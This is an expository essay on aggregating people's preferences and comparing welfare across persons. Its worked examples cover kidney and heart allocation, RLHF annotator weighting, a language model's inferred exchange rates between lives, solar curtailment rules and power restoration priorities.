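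The table shows several ways of combining the two participants' preferences, with figures rounded to two decimal places.

| Rule | Chance that Dev gets the kidney | Effect on Rosa | Effect on Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Highest total, with nobody below −0.1 | 70% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pooled training | 63% | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Follow a participant drawn at random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

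The second rule protects Sam by setting a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A designer can set the floor at zero, so that nobody does worse than with coin tosses, or let each person lose at most some fraction of the most they could gain. With only one case and two people who disagree, a floor of zero forces the program to toss a coin. With more cases, the program can often make up for a person's loss on one case with a gain on another.

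The last rule, under which the program follows a participant drawn at random, removes any reason to exaggerate. Under pooled training, Sam can gain by pretending to be certain. If he always picks Carla, the share of choices for Dev falls from 63 to 44 percent, and Carla becomes the more likely recipient. Under the random rule, only the direction of Sam's preference matters, so he gains nothing by overstating it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from using this rule has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people care strongly about something that most people mildly oppose.

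Wojtowicz and colleagues defend adding utilities by citing Harsanyi's theorem, which leaves the designer to set each participant's weight. Their framework never rescales one person's utilities relative to another's, so the unit is still how consistently each person chooses. Rosa outweighs Sam four to one because she picks Dev 88 percent of the time, while he picks Carla only 62 percent of the time. But Sam may be less consistent because he sees both sides more clearly.

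A participant who answers with perfect consistency would get infinite utilities, since no finite difference in utility makes a choice certain. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty for large numbers when they fit each person's answers. The penalty's strength doesn't depend on how many questions a person answers, so it has less influence on people who answer more. Someone who answers 400 questions with perfect consistency will therefore get larger utilities, and have more influence on the total, than someone who answers 20 that way.

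The framework's use of the word "welfare" can also be misleading. Rosa and Sam aren't waiting for a kidney, so the effect on them measures how well the program's decisions fit their opinions about strangers. Carla and Dev, whose lives depend on the decision, appear only as lists of features. When people judge chatbot answers that they might use themselves, their measured welfare is closer to their own interests, but it still reflects only which answer they picked and how reliably.

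### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to human choices about kidney patients, chatbot answers, deliveries of donated food and trolley problems. In the food data, 19 people connected with a food charity each made 45 choices between two possible recipients. The chatbot data covers 2,387 annotators. The loss in the table is the share of the highest possible total that a program gives up by following a randomly chosen participant.

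| Choices about | Answers per person | Share of held-out choices predicted | Average majority on a question | Loss from following a random participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food deliveries | 45 | 79.5% | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | about 70% | 41.8% |

The loss grows as agreement falls, as expected, since a lottery among people who all agree loses nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited. That is fair compared with their worst case, but the rule gives up two fifths of the total on trolley problems, which is a large loss.

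Among the 2,387 annotators, the highest-total rule, pooled training and the random-participant rule each left some people worse off than a chatbot that picked its answers by coin toss. Adding a floor removed those losses but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate. A designer has to decide whether protecting them is worth the loss to everyone else, and the answer depends on the unit of measurement, since a person whose scores are small can fall only slightly below zero.

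These results depend on how accurate the utilities are. The kidney data is the strongest, because each person answered hundreds of questions. About 23 percent of those questions were repeats, and people contradicted themselves on only 6.9 percent of the repeats. The trolley data is much weaker. Log loss is a standard measure of error that penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The trolley utilities had a log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting a 50 percent chance every time. They predicted the direction of a choice slightly better than chance but were badly overconfident, which suggests that they exaggerate how strongly people prefer one option to another. The 41.8 percent loss depends on these estimates of preference strength.

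Richer models of utility didn't help much. Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, so that, for example, each extra year of life could matter less than the one before. This predicted choices better on both of their measures only for the kidney data. Deciding cases as if the simpler utilities were right lost about 1 percent of the total utility.

Developers could also make pooled training behave more like a weighted sum by recording who gave each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the ordinary method can reproduce any weighted average of the participants' preferences if developers can weight each person's answers differently on each question. If every answer has the same weight, it can reproduce at most one of these averages. The researchers also point out that RLHF already sets weights through the choice of annotators, even if no one thinks of it that way.

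### Choosing a scale for heart transplants

A designer who doesn't want consistency to set the unit can fix the scale with a rule. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, for a program that assigns donor hearts in simulation. They asked people about the results of a whole system rather than pairs of patients, because they think a question such as "Carla or Dev?" confuses a policy's aim with the means of achieving it.

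Each question compared two possible systems on six measures. In one question, option B gave 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. It also meant 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could prefer either option or say they were too close to call. Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, answering an average of about 40 questions each.

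The researchers used these answers to work out how much weight each person gave to each measure. The overall scale of each person's weights is as arbitrary as the unit of Ben's utilities, so they had to fix it before averaging. They scaled each person's weights so that the squares added up to 1, and noted that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead. Both methods count someone who wavers as much as someone who is certain.

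The two rules can still lead to different policies. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six measures. If each respondent's weights must add up to 1, the first gives years of life a weight of 1, and the second gives every measure a sixth. Averaging the two makes years of life count 7 times as much as any other measure. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead, the second respondent's weights rise to about 0.41 each, and years of life count only about 3.4 times as much. The survey scores every measure from 0 to 1. A policy that gains 0.01 on years of life and loses 0.05 on one other measure would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

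| Measure | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Chance of a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 |
| Transplants for people from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

Zilberstein and colleagues tested each person's weights on ten further questions. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers, or 80 percent without the ones that respondents called too close. Language models that also read the respondents' written explanations did no better.

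The researchers then trained a program to maximise the average and ran it on American records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current American rules. The years of life gained per heart rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8 to 66.2 percent, although hearts travelled farther. But a simpler program that always chose the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 percent, so most of the improvement came from pursuing years of life rather than from balancing the six measures.

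The 95 percent figure measures how well the program serves the averaged opinions of 26 people, and most of the patients had no say. The program also compares patients with one another, because using average years gained counts a year as equally valuable to everyone who might receive a heart. The designers of the kidney program have to defend the same assumption.

### Exchange rates between lives

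In RLHF, the comparison happens between annotators. Researchers can also treat a finished language model as a single judge and infer from its choices how it compares the people it is asked about. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and fitted utilities to the answers. Some of the outcomes were quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. For each kind of outcome X, they fitted a curve

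U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b depend on X. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. To find the exchange rate, they looked for the quantities of two outcomes that have the same utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted curves put lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

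These rates avoid the problem of the arbitrary unit because one model made all the choices. Every outcome is on the same scale, so changing the scale's unit would change both sides of the comparison equally. Such a rate is like the ranking of one of Harsanyi's observers, who compares other people's situations by her own standards.

But the calculation can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose a model picks one life saved in country A over one life saved in country B 60 percent of the time. On the logistic model, that is a difference of about 0.4. If a is 1 for both countries, then e^0.4, or about 1.5, lives in B count as much as one in A. If the model hardly responds to numbers, so that a is only 0.2, the ratio is e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4. The preference between the two countries is the same in both cases, and the second ratio is larger because the model responds less to the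 number of lives.

The ratio can also depend on the quantity, which a headline that gives one exchange rate for two countries leaves out. If a is 1 for one country and 0.5 for the other, with b at 0 for both, then 10 lives in the first country match 100 in the second, but 100 lives in the first match 10,000 in the second.

The method also forces a model to pick one of two lives even if it would call them equally valuable when given that option, and the wording or order of the options may decide which it picks. A rate inferred from abstract questions therefore doesn't establish what the same model would do when sorting emergency calls or drafting an aid budget, where its instructions and the details of each case could matter more than nationality. Lei and colleagues' severity costs for chatbot mistakes have a similar weakness, since they also convert the reliability of a choice into a ratio.

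GPT-4o's ordering also gives us no reason to think that dying is a greater loss of welfare for a Pakistani than for an American. The ordering could come from texts about where aid saves the most lives, from annotators' choices, or from a pattern in the training data that no one intended. Even if a model's choices were perfectly stable and consistent, we would need some other reason to think its ranking was right.

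Everyday software can apply similar rates when the stakes are smaller. Suppose a scheduling assistant has to give either a manager in Zurich or a contractor in Lahore a call at 5 a.m. If it always wakes the contractor, we can infer that it gives his lost sleep less weight. If it does so because his time costs less, it repeats the mistake of treating the gap between Owen's £1,200 and Tess's £300 as a measure of how much each of them minds. A tester could check for this by swapping the two people's cities and pay, leaving the rest of the request unchanged, and seeing who gets the early call.

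## How much comparability a decision needs

A tester can catch a biased scheduling assistant by swapping the manager's pay with the contractor's, without measuring what an hour's sleep is worth to either of them. An official who adds up WELLBYs needs more comparability, because she has to assume that a point of satisfaction is the same size for everyone. An official who relies on the Pareto criterion assumes nothing about how people compare, but she can settle almost no disputes. Sceptics and their critics disagree most about the cases in between, where an official can compare people in some respects but not in others.

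### What each kind of comparison makes possible

In 1970 Amartya Sen made this question precise. Suppose an official has a number for each person's utility in each outcome, and a social welfare function, a rule that turns those numbers into one ranking of outcomes. If she can't compare Ben's units with Ana's, dividing Ben's numbers by ten changes nothing real, so it shouldn't change the ranking. Each assumption about what she can compare therefore determines which changes in the numbers the rule must ignore. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers treat such conditions as filters on the information a rule may use.

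The table follows *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which explains the main results to engineers. The table covers rules that work for any set of utilities, rank an outcome higher if it is better for everyone, and rank two outcomes only by people's utilities in those two. The rules must also keep a clear ranking when utilities change very slightly.

| What the official can compare | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules that remain |
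|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | A new zero and unit for each person separately | One person's utility decides everything |
| Levels only | Any renumbering that keeps all the levels in the same order | The person at one fixed rank, such as the worst off, decides (if the rule treats people alike) |
| Units only | A new zero for each person and one new unit for everyone | A weighted sum, with equal weights if the rule treats people alike |
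| Levels and units | One new zero and one new unit for everyone | The average, adjusted for how far people are from it |

The top row is Arrow's theorem, extended to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Comparing levels alone doesn't justify adding them. Suppose two people would have 0 and 10 in one outcome, and 4 and 5 in another. The totals are 10 and 9. If only the order of the four levels is meaningful, we can renumber them 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the totals become 10 and 17. Maximin ranks the second outcome higher on either numbering, because the lowest level is always in the first. A rule that ranks outcomes by the best-off person is also unaffected by the renumbering, so the official needs a further reason to prefer maximin. She could require, for example, that narrowing the gap between two people without reversing their order never makes things worse.

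D'Aspremont and Gevers proved a related result in 1977. They dropped the condition about tiny changes and required the rule to ignore anyone whose welfare is the same in both outcomes, to favour a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and to treat people alike. Only two rules meet all the conditions. One gives absolute priority to the worst-off person the choice affects, and the other to the best-off. An official who can compare only levels cannot let a large gain for Dev outweigh a small loss for Carla, because calling one large and the other small requires comparing units.

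Someone who can compare units but not levels has to rank outcomes by adding up people's numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben have 5 and 1 in one outcome, and 3 and 3 in the other. Their zeros are arbitrary, so we can subtract 3 from all Ana's numbers and 1 from all Ben's. The first outcome becomes 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and the second becomes 0 for Ana and 2 for Ben. These differ only in who has the 2, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them equally. The same steps work for any two outcomes with equal totals, and the Pareto principle then puts a larger total above a smaller one. Caradonna and Raines's argument for adding when people share a common unit closely follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's proof for groups of any size.

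Comparing both levels and units leaves the official with more freedom. In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts described the whole family of rules that remain. One of them is

W = average − γ × (average − lowest),

where γ runs from 0, which gives the ordinary average, to 1, which gives maximin. Take the impartial observer's numbers for the kidney, on which Carla and Dev have 25 and 40 if Carla gets it, and 10 and 80 if Dev does. W is 32.5 − 7.5γ for giving it to Carla and 45 − 35γ for giving it to Dev. Dev gets the kidney if γ is below about 0.45, and Carla gets it if γ is higher. Full comparability therefore doesn't settle the case, because the official still has to decide how much inequality matters.

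The adjustment for inequality also has limits. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one option and 3 each under another. An official who minimised the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would choose the second option, though it is worse for both people.

### Whether the table is too strict

Roberts himself came to doubt this approach. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), he argues that rules using only levels and units must ignore a range of distributional issues. For instance, many people think that inequality matters less when everyone is well off. Adding up the square roots of people's welfare reflects this view. It ranks 36 each above 100 and 0, as in the example of Sen's objection to Harsanyi. But if everyone has 100 more, it ranks 200 and 100 above 136 each, by 24.1 to 23.3. The table excludes the square-root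 rule because adding 100 to everyone's number looks the same as choosing a new zero, which can't change the ranking under a rule that uses only levels and units.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, thinks the mistake is working with numbers at all. Adding 100 to everyone's number could mean that we have moved the zero, or that everyone's life has become much better. The official should ignore a new zero, but she may have good reason to respond to better lives. Sen noticed in 1977 that higher numbers could similarly mean either that everybody has more welfare or that the unit has changed. Nebel would apply the rule to amounts of welfare themselves, as a builder might work with lengths rather than numbers of inches.

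A rule can refer to a particular level of welfare even if we can compare only levels. One of Nebel's examples ranks outcomes by how many people are above a certain level, and breaks ties in favour of the worst off. He compares this to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain grade on the Mohs scale. The scale ranks minerals by hardness without measuring how much harder one is than another, and the collector uses the grades only as a ranking.

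Nebel goes further and argues that such a count needs no comparison between people. We could pick a separate level for Ana and for Ben and count how many of them are above their own, just as we can count the objects that are hotter than boiling water or heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. This is a good answer to the claim that the count is meaningless without comparisons. But if Ana's level were misery and Ben's were luxury, nobody would want to count them equally. An official who defends the count will probably compare the levels after all, by saying they are alike in some way that matters.

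### Sharing cuts in solar power

Engineers already have to choose among these rules. On a sunny day, rooftop panels can feed more power into a local grid than it can safely carry, and the operator has to tell some households to generate less. Hall and colleagues show that three common ways of sharing the cuts correspond to three assumptions about comparison:

- Making the total cut as small as possible assumes that a lost kilowatt costs every household the same, so that the operator can compare units.
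- Making the largest cut as small as possible assumes that the operator can tell who is worse off but not by how much.
- Maximising the product of what households may generate, which is the Nash product with no generation as the status quo, assumes that the operator can't compare households' costs at all.

They advise engineers to publish the assumption along with the rule.

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, argue that an operator knows too little about households to compare what a kilowatt is worth to each of them. They give up independence of irrelevant alternatives and let the rule refer to two fixed points for each household. The fallback is what the household can count on whatever its neighbours want, and the best case is what it could claim if it didn't have to share the grid. The operator then gives every household the same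 fraction λ of the distance between them:

λ = (amount allowed − fallback) / (best case − fallback),

and makes λ as large as the grid permits. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after two economists who proposed it for bargaining in 1975.

Matt and colleagues show that four existing schemes are versions of this rule with different fixed points. Suppose a small house could generate 6 kilowatts and a large one 12. Each uses 2 kilowatts, and the grid can take 7 kilowatts of exports from the two together.

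| Scheme | Fallback | Best case | Small house exports | Large house exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of possible generation | Nothing | All it could generate | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Equal share of possible exports | Its own use | All it could generate | 2 | 5 |
| Equal exports | Its own use | Its own use plus an allowance that is the same for all | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal cuts | What it could generate, less a cut that is the same for all | All it could generate | 0.5 | 6.5 |

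The small house's exports vary sevenfold across the schemes, although none of them depends on how much either household cares. The operator has replaced a judgement about welfare with one about entitlement, such as whether people have a right to use their own power before anyone counts the cuts. Matt and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator can inspect and dispute the fixed points. That seems right for solar power, where households mostly risk losing modest sums. The approach would be less attractive if one household needed its panels to run a ventilator.

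Experts who refuse to compare households still disagree about which rule to use. Matt and colleagues reject the Nash product because, under it, a stronger grid can leave a household with less than before, which discourages people from improving their panels. In their simulation of five households in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, the Nash product and the rule that minimizes the total cut both treated households quite unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation.

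The operator needs little data to use the Nash product. Hall and colleagues point out that a household's first kilowatts replace expensive power from the grid, while later ones earn only the export price, so its true costs follow a curve that the operator can't see. If the operator measures gains from the point where exports begin, metered exports give the same ranking as the true costs would. An operator who adds up costs also needs to know how much an exported kilowatt is worth to each household.

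### Whether group choice requires welfare comparisons

Matt and colleagues say they don't compare households' utilities, yet their rule equalises a fraction across households. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, asks whether rules like this really avoid comparisons. Arrow and Sen originally concluded that group choice requires comparisons of welfare. Most social choice theorists now disagree, because the points system and the range rule both turn people's preferences into a group ranking without assuming that one person's levels or units match another's. Dhillon and Mertens also concluded that group choice doesn't require such comparisons when they characterised relative utilitarianism in 1999.

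Baccelli agrees that these rules refute the original claim, but he thinks a broader version survives. In the garden, the lawn with herbs is 5 percent of the way from Ana's worst option to her best, whatever zero and unit we use for her scale, so we can compare that figure with Ben's without assuming anything about how their units relate. The range rule depends on this comparison. The points system instead compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, which is also a fact about each person, though not a measure of welfare.

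Both rules violate independence, which forbids the official from looking at Ana's best and worst options to find her percentage, or at every option in between to award points. Baccelli argues that giving up independence, as these rules do, is another way of making comparisons possible, whereas economists usually present it as the alternative to comparing welfare.

He supports this with a case that requires neither of the usual concessions. Suppose each person's utility is always positive and has a true zero, but people's utilities have no common unit. The official can rank outcomes by multiplying them together. As with the Nash product, the choice of unit for Ben's utility doesn't affect the ranking, and the official never has to look at a third option. The true zero supplies the comparable information, because if Ana has twice as much utility in one outcome as in another, she has twice as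 much on every permitted scale.

Baccelli's revised claim is that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator must compare information about people, whether about their welfare or something else. Arrow's theorem describes what happens when a rule may not compare either kind. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had suggested that such a broad claim may not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the rules that escape Arrow's theorem share the important feature of letting the official use more information to make comparisons.

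His revised claim describes these rules well. But two numbers can be comparable without measuring what is at stake. Faye's wish to be near the bakery and George's need to keep his job both score 1 when the council considers only two bus stops, and those scores are perfectly comparable. Baccelli leaves whether such information is a fair basis for a decision to be argued case by case, and an official who wants to know whom a decision affects more still has to make that argument.

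### Rough comparisons

Sen also argued that we can compare people's gains and losses inexactly. His example was Nero's gain when Rome burned. We can say that it was smaller than the losses of all the other Romans combined without knowing the exact exchange rate between his pleasure and their losses. Sen's method, called partial comparability, uses a range of exchange rates instead of a single one.

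Suppose option 1 gives Ana 6 units, and option 2 gives Ben 2 and Chloe 1. Let w be the worth of one of Ben's or Chloe's units, measured in Ana's. Option 1 has the larger sum if 6 > 3w, that is, if w < 2. An official who is confident that w lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can choose option 1 without knowing w more precisely. If she is confident that Ben's unit equals Ana's and doubts only Chloe's, the conclusion is even safer, since Chloe's unit would have to be worth more than four of Ana's to reverse it.

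Now suppose option 1 gives Ana only 4. The sums are equal when w is about 1.33, which lies inside the official's range, so she can't say which option is better. A wider range leaves more pairs of options unranked. If she allows any positive exchange rate, she can rank options only by the Pareto criterion, and if she narrows the range to a single number, she can rank all the options.

In *Instances of Indeterminacy*, Piggins and Salles (2007) use an argument of Broome's to explain why being unable to rank two options differs from finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, any improvement to option 1 would make it better than option 2. But raising Ana's gain from 4 to 4.1 moves the turning point only to about 1.37, which is still inside the range, so the options still can't be ranked. Piggins and Salles also question the sharp edges of such a range. It seems arbitrary that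 a ratio of 1.5 is possible and 1.51 isn't, and some philosophers treat the boundary as vague, like the boundary of "tall". An official can reduce this worry by checking whether her decision changes when she widens the range a little.

In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) argues that many public decisions need only rough comparisons. His examples include moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor, paying for emergency medicine, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. He starts from states that combine a person's circumstances and mind, rather than from utilities, and ranks two states only where one is clearly better.

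Pivato's evidence that we can make such comparisons is that people already compare their own minds at different times. Someone choosing therapy or a university course has to compare her present life with a future one in which she will have different tastes and beliefs. She can also remember whether she enjoyed the piano more as a teenager. He thinks that people who can do this can probably compare some other minds too. A critic could reply that memory connects Chloe to her teenage self, while nothing similar connects her to Ana. Pivato's model allows for this by assuming that each person judges well only about minds fairly similar to their own, and then joining these local judgements into a larger ranking. This works only if neighbouring judgements are consistent, so the example of Kim and Lou, where plausible judgements formed a circle, suggests that the method has limits.

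An official could also build the range from the opinions of several judges who disagree about how Ana compares with Ben. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proves that under mild conditions, if the judges compare only levels and differences, merging their opinions into one set of comparisons must copy one judge. Keeping the whole range avoids letting one judge settle the comparisons, but it leaves some decisions open.

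### Whose electricity to restore first

A storm has cut off two streets, and a program has to decide which one the only repair crew should reconnect tonight and which will wait until morning. Ana lives on one street, has an income of £10,000 and keeps medicine that must stay cold. Ben and Chloe live on the other. Ben earns £60,000 and has a shop with stock that would spoil. Chloe earns £30,000, would lose an evening, and has complained the most strongly. The figures here are invented, except the median income of £30,000 and the power of 1.3 in the weighted sums, which match the earlier illustration of distributional weights.

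| Measure of the loss from waiting | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Street to reconnect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain money: what each would pay to go first | £60 | £400 | £30 | Ben and Chloe's |
| Weighted money | £250 | £162 | £30 | Ana's |
| Severity points for each type of harm | 6 | 2 | 1 | Ana's |
| Life satisfaction: points lost for a day | 3 | 1 | 4 | Ben and Chloe's |
| Capability: falls below the minimum for health | Yes | No | No | Ana's |
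| Preferences, range-normalised for this choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ben and Chloe's |

The two money measures give different answers because of the power used in the weights. With a power of 1, Ana's £60 counts as £180 and the other street's total is £230, so Ben and Chloe still come first. Ana comes first once the power is above about 1.15. The official figure of 1.3 therefore puts her first, but Freeman and Groom's plausible range runs from 1 to 1.5, so the evidence on how fast money loses its value doesn't settle which street should come first.

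The severity points are the same as the gains in the example of partial comparability, so the same reasoning applies. Ana's street comes first unless a point for Ben and Chloe should count more than twice as much as a point for Ana. But Ana's 6 points apply only if the medicine is certain to spoil. If the chance is below one half, her expected loss is below 3 points and the other street comes first.

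Chloe's answer decides which street leads on life satisfaction. Without it, Ana's street would lead by 3 to 1. Suppose Chloe spreads her answers 1.6 times as widely as the average person, and Ana spreads hers only 0.7 times as widely. Both figures are within the range Benjamin and colleagues found. Dividing by them turns Chloe's 4 into 2.5 and Ana's 3 into about 4.3, so Ana's street leads by 4.3 to 3.5. The program cannot reliably learn these figures from one phone call.

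The capability verdict depends on which capabilities the designers include and where they set the minimum for each. If they also include being able to earn a living, and losing the stock would close Ben's shop, then one person on each street falls below a minimum and the count is tied.

With only two options, range normalisation amounts to a majority vote, so it favours the street with more people. On a permanent scale covering each person's whole life, the losses might be 0.02 for Ana, 0.005 for Ben and 0.0005 for Chloe, which would put Ana's street first. But the program would have to estimate those numbers.

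Maximin needs less information than any rule that uses a sum. If Ana would be the worst-off of the three whichever street the crew visits, the program can follow maximin and reconnect her street without estimating how much anyone would lose. The usual objection is that maximin would require this even if she stood to lose only a little.

Three measures favour each street, but the count is a poor guide because the designers chose which measures to include, and a seventh could break the tie either way. The disagreements are more useful for showing what the program should find out. If the medicine will keep until morning, Ana's severity points fall to 0 and she no longer falls below the minimum for health. Suppose she would then pay only £10 to go first and would lose 1 point of satisfaction. The capability measure would no longer favour either street, and all the others would favour Ben and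 Chloe's. Asking whether the medicine will keep would therefore do more to settle the decision than finding a better exchange rate between people.

If the medicine will spoil, the program can ask about Ben's insurance. If his insurer covers all but £20 of the stock, plain money also favours Ana's street, by £60 to £50. Only life satisfaction and the range rule would still send the crew to the other street, life satisfaction because of Chloe's 4 and the range rule because two people live there.
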